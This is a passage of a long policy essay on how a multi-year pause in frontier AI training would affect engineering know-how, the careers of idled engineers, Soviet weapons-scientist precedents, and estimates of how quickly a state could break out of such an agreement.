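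If the team had strong models but not the documents, it could probably write ordinary training software quickly and follow the best public recipes. It would still need trial runs to rediscover its predecessors' private data mixtures, settings and fixes for large clusters. The models could speed up the coding and analysis, but each large trial would still need time on the cluster. A state that has downloaded open models but has no access to a leading company's files would probably be in this position.

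Keeping both the models and the training records would preserve much more than keeping either alone. The logs contain private details that a model lacks, while a model can search years of logs for a fault like the one that has just appeared and help adapt old code to new chips. A competent team trying to repeat the last run before the pause would then mainly be missing what nobody wrote down. That might be quite a small share of the know-how, though nobody has tested this at anything near frontier scale. A much larger run would depend more on the models' judgement and ability to invent, where the test results are weakest.

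## Would the work allowed under a pause keep the skills current?

Engineers could keep some of their unwritten know-how through practice if a pause left them enough of the right kind of work. None of the main proposals would end all AI work. Stockpile stewardship kept weapons scientists in practice after nuclear tests ended, but the US government set it up for that purpose, whereas a training pause might preserve skills only as a side effect.

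### What the proposals would allow

The MIRI draft would leave training runs below 10^22 FLOP unsupervised. For runs between that threshold and the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a developer would first have to submit all its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An international technical body would keep the list of approved methods, and could ask for copies of the partly trained model or order the developer to stop the run. Developers could also train existing models further, using up to 10^23 FLOP.

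Companies could keep running existing models for their customers in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues want to encourage specialised work such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robots for particular tasks. The technical body could also make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and let such projects exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. If a firm trained a driving model on 50,000 chips for several months, its engineers would keep using most of the skills that a frontier run needs.

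*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same MIRI researchers, proposes a stricter halt that covers the deployment of frontier systems as well as their development. Under that halt, engineers might lose even the practice of running the best existing models.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would allow much more, since dozens of companies would be training models at the frontier until the mid-2030s. According to Astral Codex Ten, the existing models would keep working after the companies stop, partly on alignment. The limit would then be on what a model can do, so governments could in principle still let a company do a very large training run to make, say, a cheaper model of the same ability.

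The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a slowdown that would begin if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move chips and staff into running models, building applications, or making AI and society safer. The people who moved would stay close to the technology, but few of them would be training large models.

### How large is a permitted run?

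Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s would take 11.7 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the most the MIRI draft would normally allow. Training Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate, took about 500 times as much computation.

The number of hardware failures in a run depends on how many chips it uses and for how long. Meta's job on 100,000 chips failed every 18 minutes, or about once per 30,000 chip-hours. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, as the MIRI figures roughly assume, a run at the ceiling would have about nine failures:

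(10^24 ÷ 10^15 ÷ 3,600) ÷ 30,000 ≈ 9

The expected number of failures in a permitted run is the same on 1,000 chips or 100,000, because a larger cluster fails more often but finishes sooner. At the same failure rate, a run of Grok 4's size would have about 4,600 failures. In Meta's earlier job on 32,000 chips, about one interruption in 18 was a numerical fault, the kind that took people hours or days to investigate. At that proportion, engineers would see one such fault in every two permitted runs, compared with about 250 in the large run.

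However, a company could repeat the small run often. With 1,000 chips it could finish about 30 runs a year and deal with nearly 300 failures, while OpenAI spent two years on GPT-4.5 alone. For routine skills, frequent small runs might be better practice than an occasional huge one.

The training limits in the draft apply to total computation, not the number of chips, so a company could ask permission to use 100,000 chips for 2.8 hours. This would be useful practice because staff would have to start the whole cluster without disrupting the power grid, keep the chips synchronised and recover from about nine failures. If each training step took 20 seconds, as in Meta's largest tests, they would complete about 500 steps.

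A drill this short would miss many problems. A bug that appears at random once in 10,000 steps, as one of Marin's did, would have a 95% chance of not appearing. Marin's worst trouble with its 32-billion-parameter model came after 80,000 steps. With 10^24 FLOP, a team could look for slow problems on 1,000 chips or for problems of scale on 100,000, but not for both in the same run. Problems that develop only after many weeks on a huge cluster wouldn't appear until after the pause.

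Replaying part of an old frontier run would be harder still. The draft counts any further training of an older model as post-training, which it caps at a lower level, 10^23 FLOP. On 100,000 chips, the team would reach that cap in 17 minutes, or about 50 steps.

Inspectors might also refuse to allow drills, because a drill would also be good practice for breaking the agreement. They might even make drills impossible. Scher and colleagues point out that training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow network cables could prevent training while leaving existing services online. If inspectors chose this method, nobody could practice operating a fast training network on those clusters, whatever the limit on computation.

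### Which skills would stay in use?

Running models for millions of users would probably be the largest source of permitted work. A company serves a popular model by running many copies, each on its own small group of chips. Staff have to find broken hardware, replace it and update software while the service stays online. When a chip fails, one copy stops and the others take over its users, whereas in ordinary training one failed chip stops all 100,000. Staff who only serve models would get good at replacing chips but would have no practice at keeping a single job running for months.

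The difference is smaller with Meta's newer method, which stops only one group of chips at a time, but the groups still have to stay synchronized.

Large simulations of weather or nuclear weapons offer some practice at synchronisation. Like AI training, they divide one calculation among thousands of processors that must wait for each other, and their operators save checkpoints and restart after failures. The MIRI draft allows data centres to do work unrelated to AI. Simulations don't have a training loss, though, so running them can't teach anyone to judge whether a model is learning properly.

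| Skill | Permitted work that exercises it | What would go unpractised |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing failed chips | Serving models; small and medium runs | Restarting a job that stops 100,000 chips at once |
| Keeping chips synchronised | Medium runs; scientific simulations; short drills, if allowed | Doing it on 100,000 chips for months |
| Finding chips that give wrong results | Medium runs; routine hardware tests | Tracing a wrong value in a model with trillions of parameters |
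| Judging jumps in the loss | Small and medium runs | Jumps that appear only in larger models or much longer runs |
| Splitting a model across chips | Serving models too large for one chip; medium runs | Training one model across several buildings |
| Predicting a large run from small ones | Series of runs up to 10^24 FLOP | Checking the prediction at 500 times that size |
| Preparing data | Small and medium runs; specialised AI | Choosing a mixture for a frontier model |
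| Post-training | Up to 10^23 FLOP on existing models; safety research | Reinforcement learning at frontier scale |
| Getting specialists to work together | Serving models; specialised AI | Committing most of a company to one run |

Most daily engineering would continue under this arrangement. Epoch AI finds that frontier companies already spend most of their computing budget on experiments rather than final training runs. An engineer who cleaned data, fixed training code and kept clusters working could do much the same job during a pause, with smaller models. Someone who had never seen a frontier run could learn nearly everything in the middle column of the table.

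The right-hand column covers only part of what an AI company does, but mistakes there waste much more computation. One wasted day on 100,000 chips uses as much computation as eight or nine runs at the MIRI ceiling. A team that has had years of smooth medium-sized runs may also be too confident, as Marin's team was about QK-Norm.

Safety research would keep some skills more current than others. People who study why models misbehave often train small models, train existing ones further and examine what happens inside them, so they would stay good at noticing when a model is learning the wrong thing. But they would have little reason to practise getting a giant cluster to run at 40% of its peak speed instead of 20%.

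### How well do small runs predict large ones?

Engineers call the curve that they extend from small runs to large ones a scaling law. In its simplest form, the law is:

loss = E + k × C^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, C is the amount of computation, and the team fits k and α to its small runs. In a recent set of experiments on small models, α was 0.093. At that value, using ten times as much computation removes about 19% of the loss above E, and increasing it from 10^24 FLOP to Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 removes about 44%.

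The effect of a small error in α grows the further the curve is extrapolated. In a 500-fold extrapolation, an error of 0.01 changes the predicted loss by about as much as halving or doubling the computation would. That would be expensive but not disastrous, and a team could reduce the error by fitting the curve to runs of many sizes. Marin's accurate predictions suggest that the method works well for a design the team already knows.

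Teams also have to transfer settings such as the learning rate from small models to large ones. In the formula Marin used, doubling a model's width lowers the learning rate by about 21% if nothing else changes. In 2022, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI found how to adjust a model's starting weights and the updates made to them in training so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same as the model gets wider. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, used its settings on one with 6.7 billion, and got better results than OpenAI had published for a GPT-3 model of that size.

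These methods work only if the large model behaves like a bigger version of the small ones. In 2020, OpenAI's Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small runs to work out how to divide a growing computing budget between model size and data, and recommended putting most of the increase into size. Two years later, DeepMind found that the two should grow equally. Later researchers traced OpenAI's error to the small size of its models, the parameters it had left out of its count, and a setting that it should have changed with model size. Following the advice did little harm to performance at the sizes OpenAI tested, so its own results would not have revealed the error.

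A team working under the MIRI draft could still have corrected this mistake. DeepMind confirmed its new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That training run took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the draft's limit, though the team would have needed approval for it.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Some improvements help large models a great deal but small ones hardly at all. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much more computation the models then needed. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested factors,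 the total gain was less than 100-fold.

They then compared two model designs at several sizes. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer compares tokens directly with each other and is the basis of almost all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two designs' curves to the typical scale of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gave a factor of 352.

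DeepMind's correction of OpenAI's rule contributed a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and improvements that work equally well at any size contributed 2.6. All the factors multiply to roughly 3,360. The Transformer and the correction account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that researchers may fail to recognise an important idea until they test it with a lot of computation, and that limits on computation could slow the discovery of such ideas as well as their use. They also raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse but large ones better, and a team limited to small runs would discard those methods.

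The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and a small error in either curve would change it considerably. Better settings might also have helped the LSTM. More important for a pause, the "large" scale in this study is only just above the point at which the MIRI draft would start to require approval, so researchers could have seen the whole effect using permitted runs. The study is good evidence that results from tiny models can be misleading, but it doesn't test whether results from runs of 10^24 FLOP are misleading about runs of 10^26. OpenAI's surprise at how parts of GPT-4.5 scaled is more direct evidence of that problem, although it comes from one company's recollections.

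Some of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, including a way of normalising the numbers inside a model, saved little computation but made training more stable. An engineer who judged them only by their efficiency in small runs might leave them out of a large run.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past improvements in algorithms have favoured large training runs. It considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as there is computation to exploit them, so capability would eventually stop growing if computation did. But the paper also suggests that the improvements may have favoured large runs because developers were planning ever larger ones. With a fixed limit, developers might look for methods that work best below it. If so, engineers would stay inventive during a pause but become experts in a different kind of training, and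 some of their best methods might fail in a run 500 times larger.

Past inventions suggest that people can do a lot with little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. A limit of eight H100s, or of the compute used to train GPT-2, would still have allowed about half of them. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the amount the MIRI draft would let anyone use without permission.

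Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation but often needed many chips. They were ways to do the same arithmetic faster or divide it among more machines, so researchers could check them in a few training steps. This supports the idea of short drills, because a team could practise some of the hardest engineering without training a useful model. Since this work often needs many chips, a limit on network speed could damage these skills more than a limit on FLOP.

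Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea. He left out failed attempts and the later, larger runs that tested whether the idea still worked. His figures are therefore a better guide to the compute needed to invent something than to the compute needed to establish that it can be trusted. The compute needed for invention is also rising. If past trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and, excluding innovations that need almost no computation, about 10^24 FLOP, which is right at the MIRI ceiling.

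Most of this would matter little to a state that only wanted to repeat the last frontier run, but years of small runs would prepare a state much less well to go beyond it with methods developed during the pause.

### Approved methods and banned research

The MIRI draft would stop much of the practice of training AI, as well as progress in it. It bans research that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation needed to train it. It also forbids people to teach, supervise or publish prohibited research. Teaching an established method would presumably remain legal, but experienced researchers who weren't sure what was prohibited might say less.

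The list of approved methods could affect engineers' daily work even more. Marin's team saved its 32-billion-parameter run by trying one fix after another, including a different optimiser and finally a change to the architecture. Under the draft, officials would approve a set of small changes before a run began. A new optimiser or architecture probably wouldn't count as small, so a team in the same trouble might have to wait for permission or give up. Engineers would still get plenty of practice using approved methods, but much less at rescuing a run when those methods fail.

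A freeze would also keep old knowledge useful by avoiding the kind of change that made some experience obsolete at Meta, Lockheed and the car plant. The MIRI draft bans research on better AI chips but lets factories keep making existing ones under supervision. If the chips and approved methods stayed the same for ten years, engineers would spend those years practising a small version of the old frontier recipe, and the logs of the last large runs would still be relevant to their machines. A pause that allowed new chips and new methods would leave people better at dealing with change but make those logs less useful.

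The permitted runs might shrink, however. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If research continued despite the ban and brought dangerous models within reach of a permitted run, governments would have to lower the ceiling. Even if they lowered it by only a factor of three each year, the largest permitted run after five years would take 1,000 H100s just over an hour.

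## Where would the idled engineers go?

Work permitted during a pause keeps skills current only in the people who do it. A halt to frontier training would end some engineers' main job. A government that wanted them back ten years later would have to find them, persuade them to return and get them working together again.

### How many people train frontier models?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors that six companies listed for their models, from 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708 names. They then nearly doubled that total to account for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish comparable lists. The method is rough, since a list of contributors can include people who spent only a few weeks on a project. The lists also date from 2024 and 2025, and the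 leading companies have grown since.

The number of people who are hard to replace may be much smaller. Scher and colleagues think it is in the hundreds. They cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI research lab, who said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. That is one executive's impression, and people who compete to hire stars may overrate them. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so there are also many others who already know enough to learn the work.

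A violator wouldn't need 5,000 people. DeepSeek listed 199 authors for DeepSeek-V3. A state that began a pause with 1,000 experienced engineers could lose 800 of them and still have enough for a team of that size, if the remaining 200 had the right mix of skills.

Many of the 5,000 would also keep roughly their current jobs, since most daily engineering would continue. The engineers who plan and run the largest pre-training runs are the most likely to lose their work, and they are also the ones a violator of the pause would most want.

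### Changing employers and leaving the field

These engineers already change employers often. Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, who led work on AlphaFold, announced their departures in the same week of June. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) says that a quarter of the researchers leaving Google DeepMind now join Anthropic, though this doesn't show what proportion of DeepMind's staff leave each year.

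Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, described doubts that the company could stay at the frontier. Its models had lost their top places on leaderboards, and it was releasing them more slowly than its rivals. But researchers may leave a company because it is falling behind, and Google has kept training frontier models without Shazeer and Jumper. A large company in an active field can apparently replace even very senior people.

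An engineer who leaves one frontier company today usually does similar work at another, so the field keeps her skills and the new employer gains some of the old one's methods. If nobody were doing frontier training during a pause, she would have to move to a different kind of work, so changing jobs would not have the same effect.

An idled engineer might still return to the field for enough money. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese article on departures from Google, recounts that Shazeer had left the company once before, in 2021, and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google later paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back. He had been building language models in the meantime, so the case shows that a rich employer can bring back an expert, but not how much an expert remembers after years of other work.

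Some people leave because they no longer want to do the work. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese essay, draws on *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had worked at OpenAI since 2023 on making models more capable. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later, by then frightened of the models he expected to train next. Other former employees have gone into independent auditing or public advocacy.

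People like Coxon might refuse to help a government break a pause, so the number of engineers willing to return could be much smaller than the number able to. But a government that saw the project as a national emergency could offer very high pay, and in some countries it could all but force them to return.

### Dismissing staff or redirecting them

Where the engineers would go also depends heavily on how the companies stop. In late 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticised a position he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him defining it as the view that companies and countries worried about AI should stop without waiting for their rivals, and that worried employees should quit, even if they work on alignment.

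Alexander favours a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he wants people who take the danger seriously to work at the leading companies. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes the fallback plan, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then use their lead to make it safer. Buterin objects that this is equivalent to openly racing for dominance. Mowshowitz also disagrees with Alexander, partly because he thinks people who quit and explain why do raise the alarm effectively.

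The dispute is mostly about ethics and strategy, but it is relevant to where know-how ends up. If only the worried engineers quit, those who carry on will be less worried on average, and they will be the ones with recent experience of frontier training.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving proposes that a company stop its frontier training, and possibly its smaller capability experiments too. The company would define the pause around its existing teams to limit disruption, and staff would be moved to alignment and products "rather than simply fired". It could resume training if other developers didn't pause too.

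That last condition would be hard to meet if the company had dismissed its pre-training team. Redirected staff would stay in the same buildings, with the same colleagues and records, so the company could probably restart within weeks or months. Irving admits that a conditional pause isn't simply easier to ask for. The company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies rarely do.

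His proposal suits a pause of a year or two better than one of twenty. A company might keep 300 idle specialists for a year in case training resumed. After ten years without a new frontier model, rivals with similar models would probably have pushed prices down, and managers would have little reason to keep people for a job that might never return. Iraq's similar arrangement for its nuclear scientists apparently didn't stop their expertise from fading.

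Other industries would take many of the rest. The MIRI draft encourages specialised AI, and some jobs in that field would use much of what a pre-training engineer knows. Finance would probably take some engineers too, because trading firms also run large computing clusters. People can also move from finance into AI, as they did when DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Universities have far fewer chips, so they could employ fewer engineers on comparable work, but a veteran who teaches might pass on more know-how than one who spends the pause improving a company's chatbot.

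Governments would know where many of them had gone. The MIRI draft suggests monitoring the employment of people who used to do restricted research, interviewing them, and placing American and Chinese auditors in former AI companies. If several engineers who had worked on large training runs suddenly left their jobs for the same unnamed employer, inspectors might notice. But a government that decided to break the agreement could use the same employment records to find the engineers it needed.

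### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union is the closest precedent for idling thousands of experts in a dangerous technology. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture. Western governments feared that weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea.

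In 1994 the United States, Russia and other governments opened the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, mostly at the institutes where they already worked. A similar centre opened in Ukraine. A 1992 US law also offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons or other advanced technology.

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The figure was 12% among scientists who had received Western grants and 25% among those who hadn't.

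Ball's conclusion that the grants worked is plausible, but they were not assigned at random, and the scientists who won them may have had better prospects at home anyway. The Ministry of Atomic Energy also refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed the places that designed nuclear weapons. Scientists who had worked on weapons were neither more nor less willing to go than the others. Older scientists were less willing, but that offers little reassurance about AI engineers, who are mostly young.

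Far fewer people seem to have gone than said they might. *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) reported that few weapons experts had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories for other careers. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, concluded that the feared exodus never happened, even though Libya, North Korea and Pakistan had weapons programmes at the time. Many scientists did emigrate, but to the West. The grants can't fully explain this, because Carrigan also found that the schemes to re-employ scientists had progressed slowly.

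Nobody has a reliable count of those who helped other states. In late 1992 Russian officials stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert appeared to have helped Iran with a system for setting off explosives. According to one government, he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Journalists identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet scientist, who said he had worked only on making industrial diamonds. If the agency was right, a single well-chosen expert could help another state even without a wider exodus.

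Carrigan argues that Western governments were wrong to focus on scientists being recruited abroad, because countries that built nuclear weapons almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own people abroad to learn, often under the cover of civilian energy programmes, and then brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. By 2003, while the West was paying Russian scientists to stay in Russia, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites.

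The AI equivalent would be engineers from many countries who have learned to train large models at American or Chinese companies. A pause might send some of them home. If their home country were outside the agreement, it would gain their know-how, but under the MIRI draft it would have great difficulty buying chips. For a while, the engineers would probably be more useful to a country that already had a large cluster, which in practice means a signatory.

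Russia kept its main weapons laboratories open throughout, so the Soviet case doesn't show whether a country can recover expertise after its experts disperse. It does suggest that most idled specialists find ordinary work, at home or in richer countries, and that the next generation of specialists may be harder to secure than the present one. The scientists Ball and Gerber surveyed worried that so few young people were entering their fields. A student choosing a career ten years into a training pause would have a similar reason to avoid pre-training.

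### Losing people and losing teams

A country can keep a large number of experts and still lose every team. Suppose a training team depends on ten key people, and each has a 90% chance per year of remaining available. If they leave independently of each other, then after t years:

expected number remaining = 10 × 0.9^t

chance that all ten remain = (0.9^t)^10

If each of ten engineers independently has a 90% chance of staying each year, about six are left after five years, and the chance that all ten are is only 0.5%. The 90% is illustrative, but losing at least one of the ten is also likely at other plausible rates. At 97% a year, more than half would remain after twenty years, but the chance of still having all ten would be about 0.2%.

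The outlook is much better if several people have each skill. Suppose a frontier run needs ten different skills, and a state needs only one person with each. The table shows the chance that the state still has all ten, again with a 90% chance per year for each person.

| Length of pause | Share of people remaining | One person per skill | Three people per skill | Ten people per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
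| 5 years | 59% | 0.5% | 49% | Over 99% |
| 10 years | 35% | Under 0.01% | 4% | 87% |
| 20 years | 12% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 4% |

A single company with two or three specialists in each area could easily lose one skill completely within ten years. A government that could recruit from every company in the country would be much less likely to lose one. If 12% of the 5,000 remained after twenty years, there would still be about 600 people worldwide, three times as many as DeepSeek listed for V3.

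People's departures are linked. A closure can scatter a whole team in a month, while a start-up can hire half a team and keep those people working together. A team is therefore more likely to survive nearly intact, and also more likely to disappear altogether, than if each person left independently.

The calculation also assumes that no one who leaves comes back, which is probably too pessimistic for AI. An engineer who is 30 when a pause begins would be 50 after twenty years. After a gap as long as the weapons laboratories have had, she would be 64, while a weapons designer who finished training just as testing ended would be 71. The number of AI engineers would therefore fall more slowly through age, and most of those who left early on would be changing careers, so a good offer might bring them back. Some engineers may own enough shares to retire early, though a pause would presumably make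 those shares worth less.

Engineers who are available to return may still be badly out of practice. One who has spent fifteen years in finance could start work on a training cluster next month, but she would need time to learn the current software and regain her judgement about training runs that seem to be going wrong.

### How fast can experienced people rebuild?

People who have just left one frontier company can rebuild its abilities quickly at another. In 2021, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, including several people who had led the work on GPT-3. They started with no training infrastructure and set it up in less than a year. By December 2021 they had published results from a model with 52 billion parameters, a little under a third of GPT-3's size.

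Anthropic's founders had already worked together, so xAI, which hired its first engineers from several companies, is a better test of whether strangers can form a team. It announced its formation in July 2023 and presented its first large model, the 314-billion-parameter Grok-1, that November. So the working relationships that took months to develop at OpenAI can form fairly quickly among people who already know the job, at least at the scale of 2023.

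Even experience was not essential for training smaller models. EleutherAI, a volunteer group with little money, had trained a model with 20 billion parameters by early 2022. But Google's PaLM, from the same year, was 27 times as large, and EleutherAI's members could get advice from researchers who were training models at the time.

All these teams worked with current knowledge and software. The founders of Anthropic had been away from frontier training for months at most, and they could hire more people with equally recent experience. The teams' speed is a good guide to what a state could do in the first year or two of a pause, especially if the companies had redirected their staff as Irving suggests. After twenty years, a state would more likely have some rusty veterans and more younger engineers who had done only permitted runs. The veterans could save the others a lot of trial and error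 by recognising problems they had seen before, but the group would still have to learn to work together on its first large run.

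## How much would lost know-how add to breakout time?

A state can ready its chips and retrain its team at the same time, so only the slower of those two jobs adds to breakout time. The later stages have to follow one another. In months, breakout time is roughly:

T = max(H, A) + R + s × (1 + f) × M + P

H is the time needed to ready the chips, and A is the time needed to reassemble the team and retrain it on whatever chips it already has. R is the time for rehearsal runs on the full cluster, M is the time the main run would take a practised team, and P is the time for post-training. Know-how also affects s and f. If the cluster stops more often or the chips do less useful work, the main run takes s times as long. If the team abandons one attempt halfway and succeeds on the next, f is 0.5.

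### Three worked examples

Suppose a state wants to repeat a training run about as large as the last one before the pause. A practised team might need three months for the main run. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* uses a similar figure, 100 days, for a far larger national project with 27 million H100-equivalents.

The rehearsals could be fairly short. DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 chip-hours to train V3, though Gregory Allen pointed out in congressional testimony that this covered only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. A restarting team would need experiments too, but 100,000 similar chips could repeat V3's final run in about 28 hours, so even one month of rehearsals would allow a good deal of practice.

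A practised team that took over a working data centre might need seven months in total: one to prepare the chips, one for rehearsals, three for the main run and two for post-training. If it had to spend a year building the data centre, it would need 18 months. The table gives a best guess and a range for teams that have been through a pause. All these inputs are judgements, since nobody has timed such a team.

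| Input | Practised team | 2-year pause, team intact | 10-year pause, team dispersed, models and records kept | 25-year pause, no team, models or records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reassembling and retraining (months) | 0 | 2 (1–3) | 5 (3–9) | 18 (12–36) |
| R, rehearsals (months) | 1 | 1 (1–2) | 2 (1–4) | 6 (4–12) |
| s, slowdown of the run | 1 | 1.1 (1–1.2) | 1.2 (1–1.5) | 2 (1.5–3) |
| f, share of a run lost to failed attempts | 0 | 0.1 (0–0.3) | 0.4 (0.1–1) | 1 (0.5–3) |
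| P, post-training (months) | 2 | 2 (2–3) | 3 (2–4) | 6 (3–12) |

In the two-year example, the company has moved its pre-training staff to other work instead of dismissing them, so most of the delay comes from updating the software and bringing the staff back.

The guess of five months for retraining after a ten-year pause is a month longer than xAI took to present its first large model, because the engineers would be out of practice. It assumes that stored models would do much of the coding. The old software should keep the chips fairly efficient if the hardware hasn't changed much. An f of 0.4 represents one serious false start.

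In the 25-year example, the state has lost its internal logs and trained models, and no veteran is available. It still has textbooks and whatever published papers survive. It uses its chips half as efficiently as a practised team would, so its run takes twice as long. It also wastes one complete run before it succeeds. The 18 months of retraining is the weakest guess in the table.

| Breakout time in months | Practised team | 2-year pause | 10-year pause | 25-year pause |
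|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working data centre | 7 | 8.6 (7–13) | 15 (9–26) | 42 (26–96) |
| Part due to lost know-how | 0 | 1.6 (0–6) | 8 (2–19) | 35 (19–89) |
| Data centre takes a year to build | 18 | 18.6 (18–22) | 22 (18–29) | 42 (26–96) |
| Part due to lost know-how | 0 | 0.6 (0–4) | 4 (0–11) | 24 (8–78) |

The ends of each range assume that the inputs are all at their best or all at their worst. This is more likely than it sounds, because a team that retrains slowly will probably also have more failed runs.

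In the ten-year example, building the data centre takes longer than retraining, so the five months of retraining add nothing. Lost know-how still adds four months, because the extra rehearsals, the slower run, the false start and the longer post-training can't begin until the chips are ready. If an agreement had dismantled the chip industry and a violator needed ten years to rebuild it, lost know-how would add the same four months, but few people would care about that difference in a breakout time of more than ten years.

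In the ten-year example, retraining time is the most important input when the data centre already works. Raising it from three months to nine, with every other input at its best guess, adds six months. Varying failed attempts in the same way adds about three months, and no other input adds more.

Whether the models and records survive matters more than any of these. Suppose a pause lasts 25 years but the state keeps both, and retraining takes eight months because almost all the staff are new. If the other inputs are the same as in the ten-year case, breakout from a working data centre takes 18 months, only three more than after a ten-year pause. Losing the models and records would add another 24 months. This difference partly reflects the choice of inputs, but the forgetting equation gave a similar result for long pauses.

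The 25-year example is also the least likely of the three, because many people already have copies of open models and published recipes. A state without a leading company's private files would more likely fall between the ten-year and 25-year examples.

Lost know-how adds more time when the main run is longer, because s and f multiply the run's length. If the forbidden system needed nine months of training instead of three, lost know-how in the ten-year example would add 12 months instead of 8. A state trying to build something well beyond the last frontier model might also have to redo its predictions of how the design scales, and these figures don't include the time for that.

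### A pause during which computing power grows

Companies might go on building data centres during a pause, as they would under Plan A. An economic model from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows why this would make a pause harder to maintain. Two countries stop when the leader has AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the follower is six months behind. If the follower then secretly resumes, its monthly progress is:

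progress = a × 2^(t ÷ 12) × φ + 0.106 × gap

Here a is the follower's own research speed at the start, t is the number of months since the pause began, and φ is the extra speed that researchers get from better AI. The gap is how far the follower is behind the leader's best models, which stay the same during the pause. The second term represents what the follower learns from the leader's existing work. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year.

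At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After a year it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74, even though both countries had obeyed the agreement and the gap in capability hadn't changed. The leader would therefore have less time to respond if the follower cheated later in the pause.

Gan then asks how long both countries would voluntarily keep such an agreement. In arbitrary units, each gets 2.5 from cooperating, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from a breakout that the other doesn't answer in time. A country is deterred from cheating if it has at least about a 32% chance of getting caught before it catches up. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster to maintain that chance, which makes monitoring cost more. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9 with Gan's inputs, monitoring costs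 more than either country gains from cooperating. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, neither country would join.

These dates are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, whose figures are also judgements. If the follower were six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for the agreement to start at the baseline cost of monitoring.

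The model doesn't include fading know-how, although a follower that stopped frontier work for two years would presumably be worse at it. One of Gan's results hints that the effect would be small. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.5, because most of its early progress (81% in the model) comes from learning what the leader already knows.

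The model becomes easy to extend if research productivity fades in the same way as experience did in the factory studies:

research capacity = 2^(t ÷ 12) × [p + (1 − p) × λ^t]

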